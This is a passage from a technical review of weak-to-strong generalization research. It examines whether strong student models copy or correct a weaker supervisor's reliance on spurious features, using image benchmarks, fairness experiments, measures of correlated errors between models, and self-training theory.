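| BFFHQ | Young or old | Gender | 0.5% | 19,200 | 792 |
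| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background | 0 | 4,050 | 810 |

They made BG-COCO by combining photographs of cats and dogs with living rooms, dining rooms and parks. Each dataset also has a second, balanced collection of training images, which they could mix with the first to get the minority share they wanted.

The models were five pretrained image networks: ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE. In each of the ten possible pairs, the less accurate network was the supervisor, so the same network could be the supervisor on one image set and the student on another. Liu and colleagues chose image sets that resemble the networks' pretraining data, because both models in a pair need useful features for the task. This choice probably makes the results more favorable than they would be for images such as medical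 scans.

Because they trained only the last layer of each network, a student could not learn new features for recognizing birds, only reweight the features it had. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze students of this kind, though with squared error instead of classification. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student's features can express the supervisors' largest errors. The features of a large image network can probably express the background, so a student may well inherit its supervisor's reliance on the background.

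### Adding minority images to the unlabeled data

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the supervisor on balanced data and raised the minority share of the unlabeled data from zero to the highest level the available images allowed, which was 50% for Waterbirds and BG-COCO, 40% for ImageNet-9 and 23% for BFFHQ. In the other, they trained the supervisor on data with the original, skewed minority share and raised the minority share of the unlabeled data from that level to 50%. The number of unlabeled images stayed the same throughout. The table shows how many of the ten model pairs had a weak-to-strong gain that changed in the stated direction.

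| Image set | Balanced supervisor: average gain rose | Balanced supervisor: worst-group gain rose | Skewed supervisor: average gain fell | Skewed supervisor: worst-group gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | – | 9 | – |

With a balanced supervisor, adding minority images to the unlabeled data raised the worst-group gain in 29 of 30 cases and the average gain in 36 of 40. This is strong evidence that skewed unlabeled data can harm a student even when its supervisor learned from balanced data. It is weaker evidence for the theory of mismatched shares. The added images brought the unlabeled data closer to the labeled data, which should help under that theory, but they also brought it closer to the balanced test set and gave the student more exceptions to the shortcut. Almost any explanation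 would therefore predict an improvement.

The experiment with a skewed supervisor is more informative because its labeled and test data have different minority shares. When the unlabeled data had the same skewed share as the labeled data, the gain averaged over the ten pairs was positive on all four image sets. This gain fell as the unlabeled data became more balanced. By the end of this shift, the worst-group gain was lower in 22 of 30 cases and the average gain in 32 of 40.

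The supervisor and the test images stayed the same within each experiment, so a falling gain means that the student got worse. In those 22 cases, students trained on more minority images were less accurate in the worst group, the opposite of what developers hope for when they balance a data set.

A likely reason is that balancing the data makes the weak labels less accurate. The earlier supervisor that is right on 97% of the majority and 40% of the minority would mislabel about 6% of the images at a 5% minority share, but 31.5% of a balanced set. Balancing also increases the mismatch between the shares, so these experiments do not separate this explanation from the theory's.

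A student's gain over its supervisor can shrink without the student amplifying the spurious feature. If a supervisor scores 55% on the worst group and its student's score falls from 65% to 60%, the student is still ahead. Liu and colleagues plot the sizes of the gains as curves but tabulate only their direction, so readers cannot tell from the counts how many students fell below their supervisors.

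The counts for single image sets could also be due to chance. A fair coin comes up heads at least seven times in ten about 17% of the time, and at least eight times about 5% of the time. The combined counts are more convincing, but the 30 worst-group cases are not independent, because they all involve the same five networks and every pair is tested on the same images. Waterbirds also includes mislabeled examples, as Jo and colleagues point out, so a student that recognized every bird correctly would still score below 100%.

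The minority share means something different in ImageNet-9 than in the other sets. In the skewed version, each object appears on a background taken from another image of the same class. In the balanced version the backgrounds are random, which Liu and colleagues count as a minority share of 50%. But if the random backgrounds come evenly from the nine classes, about eight in nine contradict the label. The 50% means only that the background carries no information about the class, as in a balanced set with two classes. ImageNet-9 also has no clearly defined worst group, so its results show how average accuracy changes but not which images the students got wrong.

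### Supervisors that label unfamiliar data

A mismatch in minority shares is one way a supervisor's training data can differ from the data it labels. Jeon and colleagues studied such differences more generally. They give the example of a radiologist who is used to one kind of scan and misreads those from a different machine.

They define the size of a shift as the increase in a model's loss when it moves from its own training distribution to the student's. By this definition, a supervisor trained on skewed data faces a shift when it labels balanced images. But a supervisor trained on balanced data may do slightly better on skewed images, because most of them are easy, and would then face no shift. Liu and colleagues found that students gained less in that situation, so a supervisor's loss does not reliably predict whether its labels will teach a shortcut.

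In their first experiment, Jeon and colleagues used AlexNet, trained on ordinary photographs, to supervise a DINO network. AlexNet labeled photographs that had been distorted in one of 19 ways, such as by blur, fog or noise. The student recovered 74% of the performance gap without distortion, but the gap recovered was negative for 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion.

That count comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. The gap recovered was negative for 6 kinds of distortion with AlexNet as originally trained, and for 14 when its last layer was retrained from several random starting points. The losses were small, and the largest in the retrained version was with glass blur, where the supervisor scored 9.6% and the student 7.8%. For all 11 kinds, the supervisor was right less than a quarter of the time, so the student had few correct labels to learn from.

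The researchers also used three image datasets in which the change arises naturally. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs, with AlexNet supervising a larger DINO network. The ImageNet row, where the data did not change, is for comparison.

| Data | What changed | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Nothing | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | +11.9 |
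| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | Camera location | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | +3.0 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | Hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | +0.9 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Time | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −0.5 |

The students did much worse than their ceilings on the three changed sets, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, so not all of the contrast with ImageNet is due to the change. The effect was smaller for language models. On Amazon reviews by new reviewers, three students beat their supervisors by 0.4, 1.4 and 4.6 points. In another test, the supervisor learned to judge which answers were helpful and then judged which were harmless. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the student's win rate was 61.4% and the supervisor's was 59.8%. The student's win rate was nearly the same, 61.5%, when the supervisor had learned from harmlessness judgments.

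Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy called RAVEN, in which several supervisors label each input and the student learns how much weight to give each supervisor. The student first trains only on inputs that all the supervisors label the same way. Across the three changed image sets, average accuracy was 46.8% with one supervisor, 49.7% with three equally weighted supervisors and 51.5% with RAVEN using three. The student had no true labels but usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor.

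RAVEN might not work against a spurious feature. In the main experiments, the supervisors differed only in their random starting points, and supervisors that learned from the same skewed images would probably all favor the background. They would then agree on the wrong label for many minority images, and the student would start by learning those labels. Jeon and colleagues explain RAVEN's success by assuming that the supervisors' combined answers resemble those of the best supervisor. If most supervisors rely on the background, their combined answers for minority images will follow the background instead. The results don't show whether this happens, because they include only overall accuracy, not accuracy by group.

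### A fairness gap passed on between language models

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested whether a student inherits its supervisor's unfairness. The supervisor was a version of the Pythia language model with 14 million parameters, and the student was a version with 410 million. The task was to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The data set, known as Adult, has 48,842 records. The researchers measured unfairness by the difference between the sexes in how often a model predicted a high income:

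unfairness = P(predicts high income | one sex) − P(predicts high income | the other sex)

They compared three ways of training. In the simplest, they trained both models only to predict income. In the next, they trained the supervisor with an added fairness penalty that grows with the covariance between a person's sex and the model's output. In the last, they applied the penalty to both models.

When they trained both models only to predict income, the student was about as unfair as its supervisor. When they penalized only the supervisor, both models became fairer, but the student was no fairer than the supervisor. The student was fairer than its supervisor only when they penalized both. Fairness improved by up to 3 percentage points, which the researchers describe as a 60% decrease, so the original difference must have been about 5 points. Accuracy fell by no more than 1.5%.

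The middle result is the best evidence of copying among these results, because the researchers changed only the supervisor and the student's unfairness changed with it. The pattern also held with a supervisor of 70 million parameters and students of 1 billion and 6.9 billion, all small by current standards.

However, this measure of unfairness counts predictions whether or not they are right, so it does not measure minority accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women have high incomes. One model predicts a high income for exactly those women, and another predicts it for 100 of the other women. If the models make the same predictions for men, they are equally unfair by this measure, even though the second misses every high-earning woman. A perfectly accurate model would also count as unfair if men and women had high incomes at different rates. A student could therefore correct many of its supervisor's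 errors while its measured unfairness stayed the same.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the share of actual high earners that a model recognizes among men and among women, a measure closer to minority accuracy, and found the same pattern. But the difference between the two shares can shrink because the model gets worse at recognizing high earners of one sex. Liu and colleagues define fairness by the difference in error between the majority and the minority, and they note that a student can be fair in this sense even when a biased supervisor makes it less accurate.

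In the same study, students classified the sentiment of sentences in an altered style more accurately than their supervisors did, even when neither model had special training for such sentences. The altered sentences had, for example, words replaced with Shakespearean equivalents. When the researchers trained the supervisor with random noise added to its representation of words, the supervisor scored 72% and an ordinary student 75%.

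Students were less successful at keeping a supervisor's resistance to deliberate attacks, such as misspellings chosen to cause errors. Without special training, the student was more resistant than the supervisor. Training the supervisor on attacked examples raised its accuracy on them from 71% to 78%, but the student, which learned from the supervisor's labels, picked up only part of this gain and no longer beat the supervisor.

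The researchers did not correlate any style with a label during training, so the student had no shortcut to learn, although robustness to style resembles dropping a reliance on surface wording. A test of spurious features in text would need such a correlation and accuracy figures for each group. Suitable data exist. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured worst-group accuracy on four text benchmarks, and on one set of online comments their method improved it by more than 20% over ordinary training. They did not study weak-to-strong training, but one could train a supervisor on the same benchmarks and repeat Liu and colleagues' experiment.

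### Which outcomes the experiments found

The best evidence that students drop a spurious feature comes from the image experiments with a skewed supervisor and equally skewed unlabeled data. On average over the ten pairs, students did better than their supervisors in the worst group. This may be partly because the students recognized the animals and faces better in general, since their average accuracy was also higher. Balancing the unlabeled data usually made the improvement smaller.

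The census experiment suggests copying, at least for groups as a whole. Its students were about as unfair as their supervisors, and became fairer when their supervisors did. But equal rates of positive predictions do not show that the students made the same errors on the same inputs.

None of these studies clearly shows amplification. Jeon and colleagues come closest, because some of their students did worse than their supervisors. But those results are for all inputs together, and the supervisors were often wrong on more than three quarters of the inputs, so a student could lose accuracy without relying more on any particular feature. Comparing each student's errors with its supervisor's on the same minority images in Liu and colleagues' experiments could reveal amplification.

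The most important untested case is probably full fine-tuning. A student that changes all its weights can learn new features for both the background and the bird, and it can fit the supervisor's errors more closely than a student that trains only its last layer. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students improved at first and then began to copy errors, which suggests that the length of training would matter too.

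Evidence is also missing for large language models. Liu and colleagues tested only images, and the language-model experiments did not measure accuracy in a minority defined by a spurious feature. Deliberately varying the supervisor's minority accuracy, from well below 50% to well above it, would also help. The calculations for random errors predict that a student able to detect the background will do worse than its supervisor on the minority when the supervisor's accuracy there is below 50%, and better when it is above 50%. None of these experiments was designed to test that prediction.

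## Similar pretraining in the weak and strong models

A student can correct its supervisor on a minority image only if it has evidence for the right answer besides the weak label, and that evidence usually has to come from pretraining. Suppose both models were pretrained on similar photographs, in which nearly every camel stands in a desert, and both learned to treat sand as part of a camel's appearance. If the supervisor labels a camel in a pasture "cow", the student would probably have predicted "cow" too, so it fits the wrong label immediately and stopping training early does not help. A student whose pretraining separated the animal from the setting would have to memorize that label as an exception, which takes longer.

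Liu and colleagues expect good pretrained models to represent concrete objects similarly but to differ in how they represent what makes a picture typical. In their theory, this is the only difference between the supervisor and the student.

### Overlap between the models' features

The idea that difference helps comes from *Discrepancies are Virtue*, whose theory has no groups. Both models learn linear rules from fixed pretrained features. The features that matter for the task fill *d_w* dimensions in the supervisor and *d_s* in the student. The correlation dimension, *d*_{s∧w}, measures how much the two sets overlap, from 0 for unrelated features up to the smaller of *d_w* and *d_s*. With *n* labeled examples, *N* weak labels and label noise of variance σ², the noise causes these errors:

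supervisor: σ² *d_w* / (*n* − *d_w* − 1)

student: σ² [ *d*_{s∧w} + (*d_s* / *N*)(*d_w* − *d*_{s∧w}) ] / (*n* − *d_w* − 1)

The first term in the student's brackets is the error it inherits in the shared dimensions, and the second shrinks as *N* grows. The paper's example is recognizing a car's make from either its logo or its overall design. If the supervisor uses the design, its mistakes depend on the design and are unrelated to anything a logo-based student can detect, so they average out like random errors.

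The paper's simulations use *d_w* = 200 and *d_s* = 100. By the formulas, a student trained on 10,000 weak labels then keeps about 6% of the supervisor's error if the overlap is 10, and about 46% if it is 90. With the larger overlap, the simulated student beat its supervisor but not a strong model trained directly on the small labeled set.

The evidence from real images is weaker than it looks. The researchers estimated people's ages from photographs of faces, with CLIP as the student and five ResNet image networks as supervisors. The student did relatively better when the estimated overlap was a smaller share of *d_w*. However, the networks' feature lists differ in length, so the researchers matched them with a random rotation before measuring the overlap. This destroys any real correspondence between the two sets of features, so the expected overlap is *d_s* × *d_w* divided by the length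 of the longer list, whether or not the networks detect the same things in a face. The experiment therefore compared supervisors with different numbers of features, and cannot show whether the student learned less from supervisors more similar to it.

Liu and colleagues add groups to this theory. Their matrix Ξ records only the overlap between the two models' measurements of the group features. When the labeled and unlabeled data have the same minority share and unlabeled data are abundant, subtracting the student's error from the supervisor's gives

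gain → σ_y²γ_z × [ *p_T* − *p*_{T∧S} + (η_t − η_ℓ)² (‖μ_T‖² − ‖Ξμ_S‖²) / σ_ξ² ]

The difference *p_T* − *p*_{T∧S} is the noise reduction described in the earlier paper. The other term is new and comes from testing on a different mixture of groups. More overlap between the two models usually shrinks both terms. In simulations with a labeled share of 0.1 and a balanced test, the gain fell as overlap rose. If the two models take exactly the same measurements, the student reproduces the supervisor and gains nothing, whatever the composition of the unlabeled data.

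A student can outperform its supervisor without having different features. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes such a gain for a linear student with the same capacity and training rule as its supervisor. The gain requires a limit on a resource that both training stages share, tight enough to keep out the supervisor's error but loose enough to let the signal through. Liu and colleagues assume more unlabeled examples than weights, so their setting has no such limit to prevent an identical student from copying its supervisor.

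### Equal errors in both groups

Corollary 1 in the paper by Liu and colleagues gives the student's gap in error between the majority and the minority, which is their measure of unfairness:

gap → (σ_y²γ_z / σ_ξ²) × | 2(η_ℓ − η_u) μ_T·Ξμ_S − (1 − 2η_u) ( ‖Ξμ_S‖² + ν_z (*p_T* − *p*_{T∧S}) ‖μ_S‖² ) |

The minority share of the supervisor's labeled data, η_ℓ, appears only in a product with Ξ. If the models' measurements do not overlap, Ξ is zero, and the expression inside the absolute value reduces to (1 − 2η_u) ν_z (*p_T* − 1) ‖μ_S‖². The gap then doesn't depend on how skewed the supervisor's data were. It shrinks as unlabeled data are added, and it is zero when the unlabeled data are balanced.

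If the measurements are identical, the student has the supervisor's own gap, which closes only when the labeled data are balanced. (The paper also gives a formula for the labeled share that closes the gap. It omits a factor of 2, and without that factor it gives the wrong answer in this case.)

The student's error can be large even when the gap is zero, because it still contains the penalty (η_u − η_ℓ)² ‖μ_T‖² / σ_ξ² from Theorem 2, which is the same in both groups and so cancels from the difference. The table gives an example with a labeled share of 0.1, no overlap, abundant unlabeled data, *p_T* = *p_S* = 2, σ_ξ² = 1, ‖μ_T‖² = 20 and ‖μ_S‖² = 10. Errors are in units of σ_y²γ_z.

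| | Supervisor | Student, η_u = 0.1 | Student, η_u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formulas, majority | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Published formulas, minority | 18.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Two-group mixture, majority | 1.43 | 1.18 | 1.38 |
| Two-group mixture, minority | 7.14 | 2.46 | 5.46 |

Both students are perfectly fair by the published formulas, but the one trained on balanced data has four times the other's error in each group. It also does worse than its supervisor on the majority group.

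The lower half of the table shows the errors recalculated for data that really consist of two groups, instead of the single shifted population that the proofs assume. The groups no longer have equal errors, and balancing the unlabeled data widens the gap from 1.3 to 4.1. This happens because two measurements can be unrelated within each group and still both reveal the group. Suppose the supervisor measures the color of the ground and the student measures the shape of the horizon, both of which help distinguish a pasture from a desert. The student can then learn from the horizon when the supervisor's group-specific errors occur, and reproduce part of them. A zero in Ξ rules this out only if the student's measurements do not separate the groups at all.

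### Overlap between the models' errors

Researchers seldom know which features a language model uses, but they can compare its mistakes with another model's. Equal accuracy doesn't show that two models make the same mistakes, because two models that are each right half the time may fail on entirely different questions. Raw agreement is misleading too, because two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions.

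*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure for multiple-choice questions, called CAPA, that corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is what independent models would reach, and it equals *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) × the average of 1/(number of options − 1), where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give the correct option. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Unlike error consistency, the earlier measure it extends, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

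The researchers paired four supervisors of 1–3 billion parameters with three students of 7–9 billion on 15 language tasks, and measured each pair's similarity before training the students on weak labels. Students improved more over their own starting accuracy on tasks where they resembled their supervisors less, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. However, a supervisor that is far more accurate than the untrained student will tend both to differ from it and to improve it more. After the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation.

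They also sorted the test questions by which models answered correctly. When the supervisor was wrong and the strong ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. When only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had learned some things that training on true labels did not elicit. Errors from a shared spurious feature would mostly fall among the questions that both the supervisor and the ceiling model get wrong, where neither the supervisor's labels nor the strong model's own knowledge would correct the student.

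The researchers say they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable. Another problem for minority groups is that one score covers all errors. In an example with two pairs of models on the Waterbirds training images, every model is wrong on 137 of the 4,555 majority images and 144 of the 240 minority images.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
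|---|---|---|
| Majority errors that both models make | 0 | 96 |
| Minority errors that both models make | 144 | 48 |
| Similarity score over all images | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Supervisor's minority errors that the student gets right before training | 0 of 144 | 96 of 144 |

Both pairs have the same score, but the student in pair A shares all of its supervisor's minority errors, while the student in pair B is initially right on two thirds of its supervisor's. Only a score computed within the minority would show this difference. The student in pair A also never disagrees with its supervisor on a minority image, so methods that look for minority examples where the two models disagree would find none.

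There is some evidence that averages hide shared failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading language models on a mixed set of 480 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46. A standard statistical model with that correlation predicts that all 15 would fail together on 0.11% of questions, but they did so on 3.3%. The discrepancy remained when the researchers kept only one model per provider. However, 3.3% is just 16 questions, and very hard questions could produce the same pattern without any shared shortcut.

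### Shared errors across language models

Weak-to-strong training would be safer if models from different companies made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

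Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found the same trend among 130 models, and its preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it. Choosing a supervisor from another company is therefore a weak safeguard against shared errors, and probably becomes weaker as both models improve.

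Combining several supervisors may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

It is harder to say how much of this agreement comes from shared training. Some wrong options attract almost any model, so random choice is too low a baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the other models in the pool to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers are, and counts only the agreement beyond that. This correction is sensible for finding unusually similar pairs, but if every model in the pool has learned the same spurious feature, it removes the agreement that feature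 causes, which is what matters here.

Estimates also vary widely between tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasting 568 events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. These figures overstate how alike the models are, because forecasting errors include the unpredictable part of each event, which all forecasters share. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, compared with an average of 0.90 within a group of other leading models. The same two models can evidently be similar on one task and nearly independent on another, so developers would need to measure similarity on the task they care about.

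### What pretraining contributes

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical study of what a student needs from pretraining to beat its supervisor. In the task it studies, the label is a nonlinear function of the input's position along a single direction. Pretraining uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the inputs vary most. If this is close enough to the direction that determines the label, the student starts near the correct direction. Without pretraining, the student starts almost at right angles to it, and for difficult functions it cannot learn the task even from true labels when the number of examples is only proportional to the number of input dimensions.

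The main theorem bounds the student's expected squared distance from the truth after *T* steps, apart from a term that vanishes in high dimensions:

distance² ≤ *r*^*T* × (2 − 2τ) + (1 − *r*^*T*) × (7δ*G*/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

Here *r* is slightly below 1, τ sets how close to the truth the student must start, φ is an upper limit on the supervisor's systematic error, and μ measures how strongly training pulls toward the truth. The term 7δ*G*/μ comes from the randomness of training and depends on the step size δ. With more training, the bound moves from the starting distance toward a floor, but the part of that floor caused by the supervisor's error remains.

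The researchers then fine-tuned students from 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, using smaller models from the same families as supervisors. The task was to predict which answers people prefer for helpfulness or harmlessness. Students from the earliest checkpoints did badly. With more pretraining, the students' performance rose above their supervisors' and then leveled off. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the pretrained features explained about 90% of the variation in the students' performance.

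These experiments did not vary how similar the two models' pretraining data was, because supervisor and student always came from the same family. They do show that dissimilarity is not enough for a student to correct its supervisor's errors, since an early-stage student presumably makes quite different errors but has learned too little to fix the supervisor's. The theory also treats the supervisor's direction as separate from the one that pretraining finds. If both models learned from the same skewed images, both directions would probably favor the background, and the weak labels would not correct the student.

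Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining has given the student a small set of dimensions that contains the right feature, but not the feature itself. The student then learns the feature from the weak labels, in a number of steps that depends on the size of this set and not on the full input. It also keeps its features for other tasks, some of which ordinary fine-tuning would overwrite. The proof requires a supervisor whose internal features already align almost perfectly with the true one, and it does not guarantee that the student gets closer to the true feature than the supervisor's own level of error. The result therefore doesn't cover a supervisor that classifies birds by their background. If the student's set of dimensions contained both the bird and the background, weak labels from such a supervisor would probably teach it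 to use the background. The experiments used only synthetic data.

### From dissimilarity to robustness

A student that differs from its supervisor may rely on different spurious features. Suppose the supervisor relies on the background and the student on the color of the light, and both features match the label in 95% of the unlabeled images. The student would then make errors on photographs with unusual light instead of copying the supervisor's exact errors, so a test set that groups images only by background could make it look robust.

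Comparing the five image networks of Liu and colleagues cannot separate these possibilities, because the networks differ in architecture, size, training method and training data all at once. For example, CLIP learned from images with captions, while MAE learned to fill in missing parts of images. If one pair gains more than another, any of these differences could be the reason.

A controlled test would keep the architecture, size and training method of each model fixed and vary only the pretraining images. All supervisors would learn from images in which the background goes with the animal. The students would learn from one of three sets:

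| Student's pretraining images | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Background goes with the animal | Whether a shared spurious feature leads to copying |
| Background balanced | Whether removing the feature from the student's pretraining is enough to correct the supervisor |
| Background balanced, but color of light goes with the animal | Whether a student with a different spurious feature only exchanges one minority error for another |

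The fine-tuning images would need to correlate the animal with both background and light, and the test images would need to include every combination of the three. The researchers would also have to match the students' accuracy when trained on balanced true labels, since otherwise differences in ability might be mistaken for effects of similarity to the weak model. Measuring how much the student's minority-group errors overlap with the weak model's, before and after weak-to-strong training, would show whether any initial independence between their errors remained.

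The test should include supervisors with a lasting preference for the background as well as ones whose errors come mainly from scarce data. If the supervisor has a lasting preference, a student pretrained on balanced images could still detect the background and learn from the weak labels to use it. Different pretraining would then only delay the student's copying of that preference.

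## Letting the student replace the supervisor's labels with its own

In ordinary weak-to-strong training, the weak labels stay fixed, so a student that trains long enough tends to learn their errors. Some methods instead replace the weak labels with the student's own predictions as training goes on. This helps if the student is already right where its supervisor is wrong. But if the student has learned the supervisor's shortcut, training on its own predictions can strengthen that shortcut.

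### The auxiliary confidence loss

The best-known method of this kind comes from Burns and colleagues. Their weak labels are probabilities. Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy CE(f(x), f_w(x)), a penalty that is lowest when the student's probability f(x) equals the weak label f_w(x). The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second penalty, which compares the student with its own rounded answer:

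loss = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f̂(x) is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. This is the same as training on a mixed label:

mixed label = (1 − α) × f_w(x) + α × f̂(x)

Suppose the supervisor gives a gull on a lawn a 0.3 probability of being a waterbird, the student gives it 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. The mixed label is 0.3 when α is 0, 0.65 when α is 0.5, and 0.825 when α is 0.75.

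Burns and colleagues raise α steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The largest students reach 0.5 after about 13% of training. From that point, a weak label can make the student less confident about an image, but the mixed label never favors the opposite answer, however sure the supervisor is. Whether the student has learned to use the bird or the background by then probably matters a great deal for which one it uses at the end.

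The threshold prevents a different failure, in which a model becomes perfectly confident by giving every input the same answer. Burns and colleagues set *t* so that exactly half of each batch is above it. That suits their language tasks, in which they balanced the two answers. In the Waterbirds training set only 23% of images show waterbirds, so the same rule would give at least 27% of all images the wrong rounded answer. When the classes are unbalanced, Burns and colleagues advise using the supervisor's predictions to compute the fraction that should be above the threshold. They also tried simpler losses that only reward confidence, and these gave negative results on highly unbalanced data.

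With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the auxiliary loss raised the median gap recovered on the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. Students trained with it agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, stopping training early at the best point according to true labels, instead of weak ones, added about 15 percentage points to the gap recovered in ordinary training but only about 5 with the auxiliary loss.

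The loss helped much less when the supervisor's errors were very easy to copy. When the question included the supervisor's answer, the loss raised the average gap recovered from 0.002 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. A spurious feature that a student detects easily may be closer to this case than to the ordinary mistakes of a small language model.

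Later results have been less impressive. The research group EleutherAI used a model of 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one of 8 billion and compared the auxiliary loss with ordinary cross-entropy on 21 language data sets. The auxiliary loss did better on 16 of them. If the two were equally likely to do better on each data set, 16 or more wins would occur only about 1% of the time, but tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. Where the auxiliary loss did worse, the gap must therefore have been large compared with its typical gain. EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues also found little effect with models in this size range, so the result does not contradict theirs.

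EleutherAI also tried replacing the weak labels all at once. After training a student, the researchers used it to relabel the training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, then did the same again. Performance did not consistently improve. The researchers expect that after many rounds the student would converge on whatever rule is most natural to it, even if that rule is unrelated to the task.

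Researchers still use the loss, but the similarity experiments in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* trained every student with it, so they do not show what it adds. Other methods assess the weak labels instead of relying on the student's confidence. Xu and colleagues describe a loss that changes form when the supervisor has low confidence, and *Trust Functions* (2026) trains neural networks on internal activations to identify which weak labels to trust. None of these comparisons reports results separately for majority and minority groups.

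### Self-training in a linear model

Burns and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that self-training can reduce a supervisor's bias. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves such a result for a single model that continues training without a supervisor. The model first learns from labeled "source" data, in which a spurious feature correlates with the label, and then trains on unlabeled "target" data, in which the feature is independent of the label. For example, race might correlate with reoffending in a court's records because of how the cases were selected, but not in the population.

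Each input has a signal part x₁, which determines the label, and a spurious part x₂. In the target data the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x₂ is normally distributed around zero whatever the label. The model computes a score:

score = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

The sign of the score is the model's answer, and its size is the model's confidence. Self-training succeeds if w₂, the weight on the spurious part, shrinks to zero.

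The training loss uses no labels. It is the average over the target data of

exp(−|score|)

This loss approximates the entropy of the prediction, which measures how unsure the model is. It is 1 when the score is zero and falls toward zero as the model becomes more confident in either direction. A model could lower the loss by scaling up all its weights, so Chen and colleagues rescale the weight vector to length 1 after each step. The model can then become more confident only by shifting weight between features.

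Minimizing this loss produces exactly the same sequence of models as relabeling the data after every step. In the relabeling procedure, the model labels each input with the sign of its current score and takes one training step toward those labels. Every score already has the sign of its label, so for that step the loss on the labels has the same slope as exp(−|score|).

### Why the spurious weight shrinks

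The loss has no term for the spurious feature x₂, so it is not obvious why training should remove the model's reliance on it. In the target data, x₂ carries no information about the label and only adds random noise to the signal score w₁·x₁. Whether this noise raises or lowers the loss depends on how confident the model would be from the signal alone.

Suppose the signal score is 2 and the spurious part adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. Without the spurious part, the loss is exp(−2), or 0.135. With it, the expected loss is the average of exp(−1) and exp(−3), or 0.209. The loss rises more when the spurious part lowers the score than it falls when the spurious part raises it, so training reduces w₂.

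If the signal score is 0, the same noise lowers the loss from 1 to exp(−1), or 0.368, because any push away from zero counts as confidence. Training on that input increases w₂. The outcome depends on whether the inputs with clear signal scores outweigh those near zero.

Theorem 3.1 gives conditions under which they do:

- The signal part of the data forms clusters that are well separated, so that some classifier using only the signal has a low loss. Each cluster must also have a single peak, with a density that is neither too spread out nor too abrupt.
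- The starting classifier has a low loss on the target data. Chen and colleagues describe this as being "decently accurate".
- The starting classifier relies mainly on the signal. The length of w₁ must be at least 1/2, and the variance that the spurious part adds to the score must be below a small constant, which is at most about 0.03 in their example.

Self-training then reduces the length of the spurious weight vector w₂ to any chosen ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). With a finite sample, the number of unlabeled examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so making w₂ ten times shorter takes about 10,000 times as much data.

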